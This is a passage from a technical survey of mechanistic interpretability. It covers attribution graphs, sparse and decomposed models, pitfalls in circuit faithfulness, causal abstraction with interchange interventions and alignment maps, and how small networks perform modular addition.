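$$A_{s\to t}=\sum_{\ell} z_s\,(v_t^{\text{in}})^\top J_\ell\,v_{s,\ell}^{\text{out}}.$$

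Here $z_s$ is the source's strength, $v_{s,\ell}^{\text{out}}$ is the vector it writes at layer $\ell$, $J_\ell$ describes how the stream and the attention heads carry that vector to the target, and $v_t^{\text{in}}$ is the direction the target reads. The result is a graph of features for one prompt. The researchers prune the graph, group its features, and then test it by intervening on the original model.

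For a question about the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the graph led from "Dallas" through features for Texas to "Austin". When the researchers swapped in features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". Anyone could have guessed that algorithm, so the work on rhyme is a better answer to Davies and Khakzar's objection. The researchers found features for possible rhyme words before a line began, and changing these features changed the line. They had expected to show that the model chooses its rhyme only at the end of the line.

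The method has large gaps. Lindsey and colleagues said that it gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The transcoders only approximate the MLPs, and the graphs contain many nodes that people have to group by hand. The method also holds attention patterns fixed, so it doesn't explain how the model chooses which tokens to attend to, which is the most important operation in some tasks. On the Dursley text, a graph could show that "ley" raises the output "ley", but not why the head attended to "ley", which is the central step in the induction circuit. Barez and colleagues report partial progress from 2026. After further training that makes each head attend to only a few tokens, a model performs almost as well as before and its attribution graphs need fewer intermediate parts.

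**Weight-sparse transformers.** Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI train transformers that are easier to interpret. After each training step, they keep only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero, until fewer than 1% remain in some models. Each neuron then has few inputs, and the circuits for particular tasks are much smaller. Using mean ablation, they confirm that these circuits are necessary and sufficient for their tasks.

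One circuit closes a string in Python code with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. A neuron in the first MLP layer responds to any quotation mark, and another distinguishes double from single. In a much later layer, an attention head uses the "any quotation mark" signal to find the opening mark and copies the "double or single" signal to the end of the string. Researchers still chose the task, but they could determine the algorithm directly from the connections.

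Sparse models perform worse than ordinary ones of the same size. Larger sparse models offer a better balance between performance and interpretability, but according to Barez and colleagues, they need much more computing power and are hard to keep interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. The approach also explains only the sparse models it trains, not the models people already use.

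**Parameter decomposition.** A third approach keeps the trained model and divides its weights into pieces. Consider a weight matrix of the form

$$W=u_1v_1^\top+u_2v_2^\top.$$

Each piece reads one direction, $v_1$ or $v_2$, and writes another. If an input has no component along $v_1$, deleting $u_1v_1^\top$ does not change the output. Searching for pieces that add up to $W$, with only a few needed for each input, might therefore recover the model's separate operations, even when these do not match its heads or neurons. In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), Lucius Bushnaq, Dan Braun and Lee Sharkey train a second set of functions to predict which pieces an input needs. They remove the others by random amounts and penalise any change in the output.

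This method requires neither a list of algorithms nor a particular task. But the paper's evidence comes from small networks whose mechanisms the researchers largely knew beforehand. An earlier version required too much computation and was too sensitive to its settings to use on larger networks, and the 2025 version extended it only to slightly bigger and more complex models. So far the method is a promising answer to the objection in principle, whereas attribution graphs have produced unexpected findings in a deployed model.

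### Circuits that score well for the wrong reasons

A circuit search always returns some subgraph, so the subgraph's score must be compared with a baseline. Davies and Khakzar cite cases in which knocking out random circuits had about as much effect as knocking out carefully chosen ones. Conmy and colleagues ran their searches on a model that continues repeated text and on a version of it with reset weights. All the methods matched the trained model better than the reset one. But two of them, one that learns which parts to keep and one that ranks heads by their gradients, could also fit the reset version to some extent, although it contained no circuit to find. A proposed circuit should at least do better than random circuits of the same size.

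Faithfulness scores can also be bad. In *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024), one circuit of learned features scored 0.07 and another scored 3.48, where 1 would be ideal. The higher score is no better, because that circuit favors one reading of a sentence more than three times as strongly as the full model does, so it must leave out the parts of the model that weaken this effect.

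It can be hard to notice that a circuit with a good faithfulness score combines several mechanisms. Rai and colleagues mixed addition problems with questions about which object is in which box, and searched for a single circuit in Llama 3.1 8B. The resulting circuit had a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the box questions. They also found a circuit for each task alone. The addition circuit scored 0.92 on addition but −0.17 on the box questions, and the box circuit scored 0.60 on the box questions but 0.12 on addition. Only 28% of the edges in the mixed circuit belonged to both separate circuits, and almost all the rest belonged to just one of them. A researcher who thought of the mixture as one task could have reported the mixed circuit as a single mechanism.

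A task with a single name may also involve more than one mechanism. Across 136 pairs of variants of the same task, circuits transferred in both directions in only 43. For indirect-object prompts, they did so in only 3 of 21 pairs. In 86 of the 136 pairs, circuits transferred in one direction only, which may mean that one mechanism contains the other or merely that they overlap. The 7 pairs without transfer in either direction are better evidence of separate mechanisms. Rai and colleagues suggest grouping the examples by which edges matter for each one, then searching for a circuit in each group. They treat the groups as hypotheses, since two examples can rely on different edges and still follow the same procedure.

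Individual parts can also have several roles. Induction heads supply the next token in the "Dursley" example, but in the indirect-object circuit their output instead gives the S-inhibition heads the position of the first "John". A researcher who had labelled these heads from their behaviour on repeated text would have expected the wrong operation in this circuit.

A circuit can correctly show where a computation happens without showing what it is. For the prompt "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", researchers traced the comparison to late MLP layers, which make numbers above 17 more likely. This location alone is compatible with either a lookup table that lists the permitted endings for each starting year or a procedure that represents years along a line and checks which side of 17 each one falls on. To choose between them, a researcher has to write both as variables and functions, then find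 an intervention for which they predict different outputs.

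## Checking a whole proposed algorithm against the network

Causal abstraction is a method for comparing a proposed algorithm with a network. A researcher writes the algorithm as a high-level causal model and states which of the network's activations correspond to each variable. She then changes a variable in the model and the corresponding activations in the network, and checks whether both respond in the same way. Atticus Geiger, Christopher Potts, Thomas Icard and their colleagues adapted the idea from a general theory of causal models. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) restates activation patching, concept erasure, sparse autoencoders and steering in terms of causal abstraction.

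A high-level causal model combines semantic and algorithmic interpretation. Each variable expresses a semantic claim that some part of the network represents a particular quantity and later parts use it. The functions between the variables express the algorithmic claim about how the network computes one quantity from others.

### One swap by hand

Suppose a network adds three numbers, and a researcher thinks that it adds the first two before it adds the third. Her high-level causal model has the inputs $a$, $b$ and $c$, one intermediate variable and an output:

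$$S=a+b,\qquad Y=S+c.$$

Her alignment map assigns $S$ to some set of activations, for example four neurons in the second layer.

She tests the high-level causal model with an interchange intervention. She runs the network on a *source* input and records the activations assigned to $S$. Then she runs it on a *base* input, overwrites the same activations with the recorded ones, and lets the network finish. She does the same to the causal model on paper, taking $S$ from the source and $c$ from the base.

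With the base (1, 2, 3) and the source (4, 6, 8), the network normally outputs 6 and 18. In the source $S$ is 10, so the model predicts $10+3=13$ after the swap. Other outputs would suggest that the activations hold something else:

| What the overwritten activations hold | Output after the swap |
|---|---|
| $a+b$ | 10 + 3 = 13 |
| $b+c$ | 1 + 14 = 15 |
| $a$ alone | 4 + 2 + 3 = 9 |
| $b$ alone | 1 + 6 + 3 = 10 |
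| The finished total | 18 |
| Nothing that the network uses | 6 |

The researcher could instead use (2, 1, 8) as the source. Its first two numbers also add up to 3, so her model predicts that the output will stay at 6. If the activations held only $a$, it would change to 7. Causal scrubbing, a related method, relies on swaps like this one. As Barez and colleagues describe it, the researcher replaces activations with those from inputs that her hypothesis treats as equivalent and checks whether the network's behaviour stays the same. Such swaps can reveal that a location carries information the hypothesis leaves out, but they can't show that the network uses the location, because overwriting activations that the network ignores also leaves the output at 6.

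One correct prediction could be luck, so researchers test many pairs. The interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of a variable $V$ over $N$ pairs of a base $b_i$ and a source $s_i$ is

$$\mathrm{IIA}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf 1\Big[f\big(b_i;\,V\leftarrow s_i\big)=A\big(b_i;\,V\leftarrow s_i\big)\Big].$$

Here $f$ is the network's top answer after the swap, $A$ is the output of the high-level causal model after the same swap, and $\mathbf 1$ is 1 if they agree and 0 otherwise. If they agree on every possible swap, including swaps of several variables from different sources, the high-level causal model is an abstraction of the network on those inputs.

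An IIA should be compared with two other numbers. One is the score of a swap that does nothing, which can be about 50% if the task has only two answers. The other is the network's accuracy without any swap. A network that adds correctly 70% of the time should not reach an IIA of 95%. If it does, something other than the network is probably producing the answers.

Even a perfect IIA does not show how the network gets from $a$ and $b$ to $S$. The network could add digit by digit or look the sum up in a table. To test which it does, the researcher needs a more detailed model with additional variables.

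### Learning where to make the swap

A network may hold $S$ without giving it any neurons of its own. Take a layer with two units,

$$h_1=0.6\,S-0.8\,c,\qquad h_2=0.8\,S+0.6\,c,$$

and an output of $-0.2\,h_1+1.4\,h_2$, which equals $S+c$. The base gives the activations (−0.6, 4.2) and the source gives (−0.4, 12.8). Copying the first unit from the source to the base changes the output to 5.96, and copying the second changes it to 18.04. Neither is close to 13.

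Yet the layer does hold $S$, along the direction (0.6, 0.8), with $c$ at right angles to it. If the researcher rotates the coordinates, the first new coordinate is $0.6h_1+0.8h_2=S$ and the second is $-0.8h_1+0.6h_2=c$. She can now copy the 10 from the source, keep the 3 from the base, and rotate back. The activations become (3.6, 9.8), and the network outputs 13. For a rotation $R$ of any size, the overwritten activation is

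$$h'=R^{\top}\big(P\,R\,h_{\text{source}}+(I-P)\,R\,h_{\text{base}}\big),$$

where $P$ keeps the coordinates assigned to the variable and sets the others to zero.

In a real network nobody knows $R$ beforehand. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns it. The researcher chooses a layer and a number of coordinates for each variable, and draws many pairs of base and source. For each pair, the high-level causal model supplies the output $y_i$ that the network should give after the swap. Gradient descent then adjusts $R$ to lower

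$$L=-\sum_i\log p\big(y_i\mid b_i,\;h\leftarrow h'_i\big)$$

while the network's own weights stay fixed. Finally, the researcher measures the IIA on new pairs. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes the method as activation patching in a transformed basis, with one subspace for each variable and another for activity that does not affect the behaviour. A later version, Boundless DAS, also learns how many coordinates a variable needs, which researchers had to find by trial and error before *Interpretability at Scale* (2023).

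One early success involved a network that judges whether two pairs of objects are alike, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or differ in both. The candidate algorithm, described earlier with the variables $B_1$ and $B_2$, compares the first two objects, compares the last two, and then compares the results. Geiger and colleagues recall that the search for an alignment failed when it treated sets of neurons as variables, but that the alignment was perfect after a rotation of the layer.

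With DAS, the researchers also found a perfect alignment for lexical entailment, the relation that holds between "puppy" and "dog" because every puppy is a dog. But they could break the representation of this relation down into representations of the individual words. The sum has a similar problem. If a layer stores $a$ and $b$ in separate units and the researcher overwrites both, the output is $4+6+3=13$, as her model predicts, although the layer has not yet added $a$ and $b$. Overwriting only the unit for $a$ gives 9, which shows that the two values are stored separately. The first result still counts as a success under the definition of causal abstraction, because the two units together determine $S$. To claim that the network has already computed $S$ at this layer, a researcher must also test the parts. In the same/different network, the researchers could not break the representation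 of sameness down into representations of the objects.

### With a free choice of map, every algorithm fits

DAS trains the alignment map on the answers that the algorithm ought to give. A rotation has little room to produce those answers by itself, but the definition of causal abstraction does not require a rotation. It allows any map that one can invert. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this freedom makes the definition empty. Any algorithm for a task is then an abstraction of any network that meets five conditions:

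1. The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
2. Different inputs lead to different activations at every layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
3. At every layer, each possible output has some activation that would produce it.
4. The network has enough neurons, in the right order, to give each variable one of its own and leave at least one unused in every layer.
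5. The network solves the task.

The theorem covers only interchange interventions, including those whose values come from earlier swaps.

The sum example shows roughly why this holds. Suppose an arbitrary algorithm computes $D=a-b$ and $E=2b+c$ and adds them. It gives the right total, and if $D$ from (4, 6, 8) is swapped into (1, 2, 3), it predicts $-2+7=5$. Only the base input (1, 2, 3) produces its activations, so an unrestricted map can identify that input from them and store this information in the unused coordinates. When the coordinate for $D$ is set to −2, the inverse of the map can compute the predicted answer, 5, and return an activation from which the network outputs 5. The third condition guarantees that such an activation exists. The map therefore does the arithmetic, and the network only has to produce different activations for different inputs and be able to output 5.

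The two-unit layer above does not meet the second condition, since (1, 2, 3) and (2, 1, 3) give the same $S$ and $c$ and therefore the same activations. If this layer held $b+c$, then taking $b+c$ from the source (4, 6, 8) should give 15 for the base (1, 2, 3) and 16 for the base (2, 1, 3), but no map can get both from identical activations. An algorithm can therefore be refuted when a layer discards information, however flexible the map is. Transformers rarely discard information this way. Sutter and colleagues show that, ignoring rounding, untrained transformers almost surely keep different inputs apart, and they cite evidence that trained ones nearly do.

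### Experiments on untrained networks

A theorem about which maps exist doesn't show whether anyone could find them, so Sutter and colleagues trained three types of alignment map. The first used the neurons as they are, the second was a linear map of the kind DAS learns, and the third was a nonlinear map computed by a reversible neural network.

The first experiment used the same/different task and a small three-layer network. With linear maps, the IIA fell sharply in the third layer, which would usually be taken to mean that the network no longer holds the results of the separate comparisons there. With nonlinear maps, the IIA was nearly perfect at every layer. So the type of map can affect findings about where a variable is stored as much as findings about whether the network has it. The most flexible maps also reached an IIA above 80% on a network with random weights.

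IIA stayed at about 50% with every type of map for another algorithm, which copies the first object and then computes the answer in one step. The group suspects that the reversible network was too small, because further tests suggested that the activations do encode the first object.

The group then tested Pythia, a family of language models whose developers also released versions from earlier in training. The task was to name the indirect object, as in Wang and colleagues' study of GPT-2 small, but the algorithm was much simpler. Its single variable records which of the two people is giving, and the algorithm outputs the other person's name. Of the four models tested, only those with 160 million and 410 million parameters had learned the task. Nonlinear maps nevertheless aligned the algorithm with all four, and did so perfectly when the models still had random weights.

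These untrained models fail the fifth condition, so the theorem doesn't cover them. When the researcher swaps nothing, the map and its inverse cancel out and the model gives its own useless answer. But the correct name appears when she makes a swap, so the ability to produce it can only have come from the map.

The 410-million-parameter model began to solve the task around training step 3,000. An eight-layer nonlinear map had nearly perfect IIA throughout training, even before that point, so its IIA gives no information about what the model learned. Maps of one or two layers reached perfect IIA only as training went on. Linear maps came close only at the end, and their IIA roughly followed the model's accuracy. Linear maps therefore seem to be the better tool, though Sutter and colleagues admit that they cannot support this impression with a formal argument. Linear maps sometimes scored higher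 than the model, so they too may have learned part of the task.

### Can new inputs settle the matter?

The philosophers Hilary Putnam (1988) and John Searle (1992) made a similar point when they argued that simple definitions of implementing a computation are so permissive that they become trivial. People hoped to avoid this problem by also requiring the causal structure to match, but the new theorem suggests that this requirement is not enough.

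Geiger and colleagues, in the paper that supplied the same/different algorithm, accept the theorem and keep the definition. Using the map, a researcher can make the network respond to every change as the algorithm would. On their view of causation, which ties it to manipulation and control, implementation requires nothing more. But they deny that every true claim that a network implements an algorithm explains much. People want to know what the system will do on inputs nobody has tried or after further training, often in a task nobody has fully defined. They almost never want to understand one fixed list of inputs and outputs.

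Suppose a model can tell whether a price in dollars lies between two others. If it has a general procedure for comparing numbers and can feed new inputs into that procedure, it should also handle prices in Turkish lira. An algorithm that the researcher has forced onto the network with a contrived map gives no reason to expect this. Geiger and colleagues cite experiments in which variables located with linear maps helped predict how well a model would perform on changed versions of a task.

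The Pythia experiments give this reply some support. When Sutter and colleagues tested a map on new examples, the IIA was close to perfect for names in the map's training data but low for names absent from it. Barez and colleagues suspect that such false positives come from test sets that are too small. The result with the names suggests that variety matters more than size, because a thousand more sentences about the same people would not have revealed the map's failure on new names.

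Generalisation is not a sufficient test, however, because a flexible map could contain a working adder of its own. The map would then pass the test on numbers outside its training data, even if the network did none of the adding. Geiger and colleagues also describe the maps as strikingly hard to learn, which is true for the algorithm that copies the first object but hardly for the others.

### Restricting the map

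The other remedy is to limit the maps in advance, usually to linear ones. This rules out an eight-layer map, but the researcher can then conclude only that the network implements this algorithm *if* it encodes these variables linearly. The algorithmic claim now depends on a semantic assumption. She also can't use the result as evidence that the encoding is linear, since she never looked for any other kind.

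The condition is safer for some networks than for others. Geiger and colleagues know of no pretrained large language model that encodes a variable of this sort nonlinearly, although some features take up several dimensions. But they do know of small recurrent networks that learned to repeat sequences and encoded a symbol's position in the length of a vector and its identity in the direction. No linear map can separate the two. Sutter and colleagues cite other work that found nonlinear encodings, including encodings of syntactic structure in language models. They advise using linear maps when there is reason to think the encoding is linear, and otherwise reporting how the IIA changes as the map becomes more complex.

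The debate about probes was similar, and Sutter and colleagues mention that other researchers have adapted Hewitt and Liang's control tasks to causal abstraction. The simplest control is to run the same search, with the same type of map, on a copy of the network with random weights. If the IIA is almost as high on the random network, the result on the trained network means little.

### When several algorithms fit

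Restricting the maps to rotations doesn't guarantee a single answer either. For example, a layer could store $a$, $b$ and $c$ in three separate units, and the next step could add all three. If we rotate the layer so that one coordinate lies along $(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$, that coordinate measures $a+b$. Swapping it gives 13, as $(a+b)+c$ predicts. But swapping a coordinate along $(0,1,1)/\sqrt2$ gives 15, as $a+(b+c)$ predicts. Both algorithms pass every test, and so does the one that starts with $a+c$. The network follows none of these orders, since it adds the three numbers in a single step.

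The many perfect circuits and alignments that Méloux and colleagues counted in their tiny XOR network are cases of the same non-identifiability. They checked every candidate, so these explanations do pass, and better data would not have eliminated them. Checking every candidate is possible only in very small networks, and nobody knows how the counts change with size. A larger network has more places where an algorithm could fit, but if its task is also harder, fewer algorithms solve it.

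Researchers draw different conclusions from this ambiguity. Williams and colleagues see no need for a uniquely correct explanation, and Geiger and colleagues think control is the most anyone could ask for when explaining one precisely defined behaviour. Méloux and colleagues point to a framework that requires an explanation to satisfy several complementary criteria, so that other evidence can decide between explanations when one test cannot. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* argues that an alignment is necessary but not sufficient, because the ambiguity makes it hard to tell whether an interpretation is faithful to the model. It therefore compares models without naming their algorithms.

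The three orders of addition suggest that whether a tie matters depends on why the candidates tie. Their tie is harmless and even informative, because it shows that there is no answer to which two numbers this network adds first. But when the silly algorithm with $a-b$ needs an unrestricted map to pass, its success comes from the map and will not help anyone predict the network. A researcher who finds two algorithms that fit should therefore look for an input or a change to the network for which they make different predictions, as with the three XOR networks above.

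### How benchmarks score these claims

Each group used to test its method on its own tasks with its own measure. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025) introduces a shared test, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, with four tasks and five models. It has one track for circuits and one for causal variables, the benchmark's term for the variables of a high-level causal model.

On the circuit track, a method has to find the components and connections that matter most for a task. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports on a competition that used the benchmark. Participants submit circuits of several sizes, or an importance score for every component, and the organisers measure the area under the curve of faithfulness against circuit size. A method therefore can't win by doing well at only one size. According to Mueller and colleagues, the best methods were attribution,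 which estimates the effect of each part from gradients, and mask optimisation, which learns which parts to keep. Competitors later improved on these results by combining existing methods and by filtering out components whose contribution was unstable.

On the causal variable track, participants submit a location in the model and a *featurizer* (another name for an alignment map), which is a function that turns the activations there into features. The organisers intervene on the variable in this feature space and check whether the model's behaviour changes as it should. DAS did best, while sparse autoencoder features did no better than plain neurons. This suggests that the units that are easiest to label are not necessarily the ones that encode the algorithm's variables. However, the comparison favours DAS because, unlike a sparse autoencoder, it trains on examples of the variable in question.

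In the competition, methods that used nonlinear functions in training brought substantial further gains on this track. The experiments on untrained models are a reason to interpret these gains cautiously, because a higher score alone cannot show whether a more flexible map found a variable that a rotation misses or did more of the computation itself. The circuit track scores how well a method identifies the parts that matter, and the causal variable track scores how well it locates a given variable, so neither requires a method to find the algorithm.

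Barez and colleagues propose a wider set of checks, meant for features, probes and steering vectors as well as circuits. They group them under five dimensions and suggest several metrics for each:

| Dimension | What it asks | One of the metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Do the importance scores match the effects of real interventions? | Correlation between scores and measured effects |
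| Completeness | How much of the behaviour do the identified parts account for? | Share of inputs on which intervening on them has a meaningful effect |
| Stability | Does the finding survive changes that should not matter? | Agreement between runs with different random seeds |
| Causal validity | Are the parts necessary, sufficient and specific to the behaviour? | Share of performance lost when one ablates them |
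| Human interpretability | Does the explanation help people? | Gain in people's accuracy when they predict the model's behaviour on new inputs |

Interchange interventions fall under causal validity, as do tests that remove either the identified parts or everything else and compare the result with that for the same number of random parts. Barez and colleagues write that circuits are rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, and that they typically explain 60–80% of the variance in behaviour. The human interpretability metric comes closest to what Geiger and colleagues ask of an explanation, because it tests predictions on inputs not used to build the explanation.

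Specificity is the effect of an intervention on the target behaviour divided by the sum of its effects on the target and on a set of control behaviours, so it depends on how many controls are used. If the effect is 2 on the target and 0.5 on a single control, specificity is $2/2.5=0.8$. With three such controls, the same intervention has a specificity of $2/3.5\approx0.57$. The group concedes that other metrics could also be reasonable and that thresholds for success may be arbitrary. It also warns that a full evaluation may require too many resources for large studies, especially since the human part needs volunteers and time.

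No metric in the framework measures how flexible an alignment map is. The framework's recommended baselines include random directions, principal components, single neurons and probes. For a claim about a whole algorithm, they should also include a copy of the network with random weights, because this comparison showed how flexible the eight-layer maps were.

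## How networks add numbers, as a worked case

Addition modulo $n$ is ordinary addition that starts again from zero on reaching $n$. Hours on a clock work this way with $n=12$, so 10 + 3 = 1. The task has become a standard test case for interpretability because small networks learn it perfectly and researchers can run them on every possible input. Researchers now largely agree on how these networks represent numbers, but their account of what the networks do with those representations has changed several times since 2023.

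### Numbers on circles

Most of the experiments use $n=59$. The network receives two tokens, $a$ and $b$, turns each into a learned vector called an embedding, and outputs a logit for each of the 59 possible answers $c$. The tokens are just 59 different symbols, and nothing about them shows that 8 comes after 7. Yet training arranges the embeddings in circles. If we write $\theta_x$ for the angle $2\pi fx/n$, the embedding of $a$ contains the pair

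$$E_a=(\cos\theta_a,\ \sin\theta_a),$$

and the embedding of $b$ contains the same pair for $\theta_b$. The frequency $f$ is a whole number that says how often we go round the circle while counting from 0 to $n$. With $f=1$, 7 and 8 are neighbours on the circle. With $f=17$, they are more than a quarter of a turn apart. A network usually has a handful of circles with different frequencies, each in its own pair of dimensions.

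This is a semantic finding, and *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) calls it a robust regularity, citing seven studies. There is also evidence that the networks use the circles. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two kinds of one-layer transformer, one with ordinary trainable attention and one with constant attention, which gives both tokens the same weight whatever they are. When they deleted everything from the embeddings except three circles, the first network still answered every problem correctly, and the second answered 91.4% correctly.

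The agreement is incomplete. Only 34% of the group's one-layer transformers passed its strict test for circular embeddings, and only 6–12% of those with two to four layers. In some that failed, the embeddings lay along a line or a more complicated curve. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) reports broader support for a weaker claim. In networks of many sizes and depths, the input to nearly every first-layer neuron is close to the sum of two waves of the same frequency, one in $a$ and one in $b$.

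### Adding angles: the Clock

Neel Nanda and colleagues proposed the first detailed algorithm in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023). Zhong and colleagues later named it the Clock. It adds the two angles by means of the standard identities

$$\cos(\theta_a+\theta_b)=\cos\theta_a\cos\theta_b-\sin\theta_a\sin\theta_b,$$
$$\sin(\theta_a+\theta_b)=\sin\theta_a\cos\theta_b+\cos\theta_a\sin\theta_b.$$

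The result is the point on the circle that belongs to $a+b$. The circle takes care of the modulus, because an angle of more than a full turn ends up at the same point as its remainder. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) contrasts this with a slide rule, which adds by laying lengths along a line. The network then compares the point with each candidate answer through an inner product:

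$$Q^{\text{Clock}}_{abc}=\cos(\theta_a+\theta_b)\cos\theta_c+\sin(\theta_a+\theta_b)\sin\theta_c=\cos(\theta_a+\theta_b-\theta_c).$$

This logit is largest when $c=a+b$ modulo $n$. If there are several circles, the network adds up their logits.

The identities require the network to multiply a number that depends on $a$ by one that depends on $b$. Trainable attention can do this because a head multiplies values by attention weights, and both depend on the input. Zhong and colleagues suspected that their second network used another procedure because its attention was constant and so couldn't do this multiplication.

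### Adding vectors: the Pizza

The Pizza averages the two embeddings instead of multiplying their coordinates. The identities for sums of cosines and sines give

$$\frac{E_a+E_b}{2}=\cos\!\left(\frac{\theta_a-\theta_b}{2}\right)\left(\cos\frac{\theta_a+\theta_b}{2},\ \sin\frac{\theta_a+\theta_b}{2}\right).$$

The midpoint lies inside the circle, at half the angle of the sum. When the factor in front is negative, the midpoint falls on the opposite side of the centre, so the midpoints of pairs with the same sum lie on one line through the centre. The network only has to determine which line the midpoint is on, which the group pictures as finding the right pair of opposite pizza slices.

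Doubling the midpoint's angle gives the angle of $a+b$ and removes the ambiguity between opposite sides, because half a turn doubled is a full turn. No multiplication of inputs is necessary for this, since $|\cos t|-|\sin t|$ is roughly $\cos 2t$, and two ReLU units can compute an absolute value as $|x|=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$. The midpoint's distance from the centre remains as a factor in the logits:

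$$Q^{\text{Pizza}}_{abc}\approx\left|\cos\frac{\pi f(a-b)}{n}\right|\cos(\theta_a+\theta_b-\theta_c).$$

For $n=59$ and $f=1$, the factor is about 0.86 for the pair (10, 20) and about 0.03 for (0, 29). The numbers 0 and 29 are almost opposite each other on the circle, so their midpoint is very close to the centre and its direction from the centre is hard to determine. The Clock and the Pizza give the same answers, but their margins differ. With the Clock, the correct answer scores $1-\cos(2\pi/59)\approx0.0057$ higher than the next-best answer for both pairs. With the Pizza, the margin is about 0.0049 for (10, 20) but only 0.00015 for (0, 29).

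A network can avoid this weakness by using several frequencies. With $f=2$, the factor for (0, 29) is almost 1, because 0 and 29 are neighbours on that circle. When Zhong and colleagues restricted the constant-attention network to one circle, its accuracy fell to 32.8%, and it got every pair wrong for certain values of $a-b$. The network with trainable attention did not depend on $a-b$ in this way.

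### Tests to tell them apart

Zhong and colleagues used these differences to define two measures. One, *gradient symmetricity*, is the average cosine similarity between a logit's gradients with respect to $E_a$ and $E_b$. The Pizza uses only the sum $E_a+E_b$, so the two gradients are identical. In the Clock, the gradient with respect to $E_a$ depends on $E_b$ and vice versa, so they generally differ.

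*Distance irrelevance* is the average standard deviation of the correct answers' logits among pairs with the same $a-b$, divided by the standard deviation of those logits over all pairs. It is 0 if $a-b$ explains all the variation and close to 1 if it explains none.

| | Constant attention | Trainable attention |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 0.99 | 0.33 |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
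| Accuracy with three circles | 91.4% | 100% |

The group then trained networks whose attention mixed the two kinds. As the share of trainable attention rose, the networks switched fairly sharply from Pizza-like to Clock-like values, and wider networks switched at a higher share. Some networks had values in between, perhaps because they used one procedure on some circles and the other on the rest.

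Fitting the two formulas to a network's logits would seem an obvious further test. On single circles of the constant-attention network, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variance and the Clock formula 75%. But the formulas are so similar that a good fit means little by itself. If we average over all inputs, the squared correlation between them is

$$\frac{(2/\pi)^2}{1/2}=\frac{8}{\pi^2}\approx0.81,$$

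since $|\cos|$ has a mean of $2/\pi$ and a mean square of $1/2$. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports the same number from artificial logits: each formula explains 0.81 of the variance of the other. It is more informative to ask what one formula adds to the other. In that paper's networks, adding the Pizza formula to the Clock formula raised the explained variance by at most 0.0012, compared with 0.19 for artificial Pizza logits. Their distance irrelevance was also high, between 0.976 and 0.990.

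### What the MLP computes

Zhong and colleagues had checked that the MLP doubles the angle by running it on all inputs, which does not explain how it does so. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, supplied an explanation for networks with constant attention. Each neuron mostly responds to one frequency, with some phase shift $\phi_i$, and its output weights have the same frequency and twice the phase shift. Leaving aside the Pizza factor, the neurons of one frequency together contribute

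$$\sum_i w_i\,\mathrm{ReLU}\!\left[\cos\!\left(\frac{\theta_a+\theta_b}{2}+\phi_i\right)\right]\cos(\theta_c+2\phi_i).$$

With many neurons and evenly spread phases, this sum approximates an integral over $\phi$, which equals $\tfrac23\cos(\theta_a+\theta_b-\theta_c)$. Each neuron acts like one rectangle in an estimate of the area under a curve. In the network the group studied most closely, the approximation was off by 3–5%. The group could prove from the weights alone, without running every input, that the error is at most 48–70%, depending on the frequency. In 100 of its 151 networks, every neuron had the same main frequency in its input and its output, as the explanation requires.

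The same study found a problem with the Pizza account. The logits of a supposed Pizza network fitted the Clock formula better than the Pizza formula, with an $R^2$ (share of variance explained) of 0.98 against 0.86. The network's constant attention rules out the Clock's multiplication, so it must have produced Clock-like logits in some other way.

The explanation lies in a weaker second frequency in most neurons, twice the main one. It adds to the logits a term proportional to $-\cos(\theta_a-\theta_b)\cos(\theta_a+\theta_b-\theta_c)$, which favours the right answer exactly where the Pizza is weak. A Fourier series shows why this brings the logits close to the Clock's. With $x=(\theta_a-\theta_b)/2$,

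$$|\cos x|=\frac{2}{\pi}+\frac{4}{3\pi}\cos 2x-\frac{4}{15\pi}\cos 4x+\dots$$

The new term has the form $-\cos 2x$, so at the right strength it cancels the largest part of the variation. The factor for (10, 20) would then fall from 0.86 to about 0.66, and the factor for (0, 29) would rise from 0.03 to about 0.45.

Zhong and colleagues had already seen circles of double frequency that contribute a term of the same form. They thought these circles mattered little, because the network reached 99.7% accuracy without them. That result is compatible with the later finding, since accuracy depends only on which logit is largest and not on its lead over the others. But the later finding weakens the tests, because a network that adds vectors can still produce Clock-like logits. Such logits are therefore not good evidence of multiplication.

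### One template for all networks

McCracken and colleagues argued that the dispute focused on too small a part of the network. Both procedures describe how the network handles one frequency, but no single frequency puts the correct answer far ahead of the others. The group studied how the frequencies work together, which they compared to the Chinese Remainder Theorem.

According to this theorem, if $n$ is a product of factors, no two of which share a divisor greater than 1, a number's remainders after division by each factor determine the number modulo $n$. For example, $91=7\times13$. If $c$ leaves remainder 3 after division by 7, it is one of 3, 10, 17, 24 and so on. If it leaves remainder 10 after division by 13, it is one of 10, 23, 36 and so on. The only number from 0 to 90 on both lists is 10. Each list is a *coset*, a set of numbers with the same remainder.

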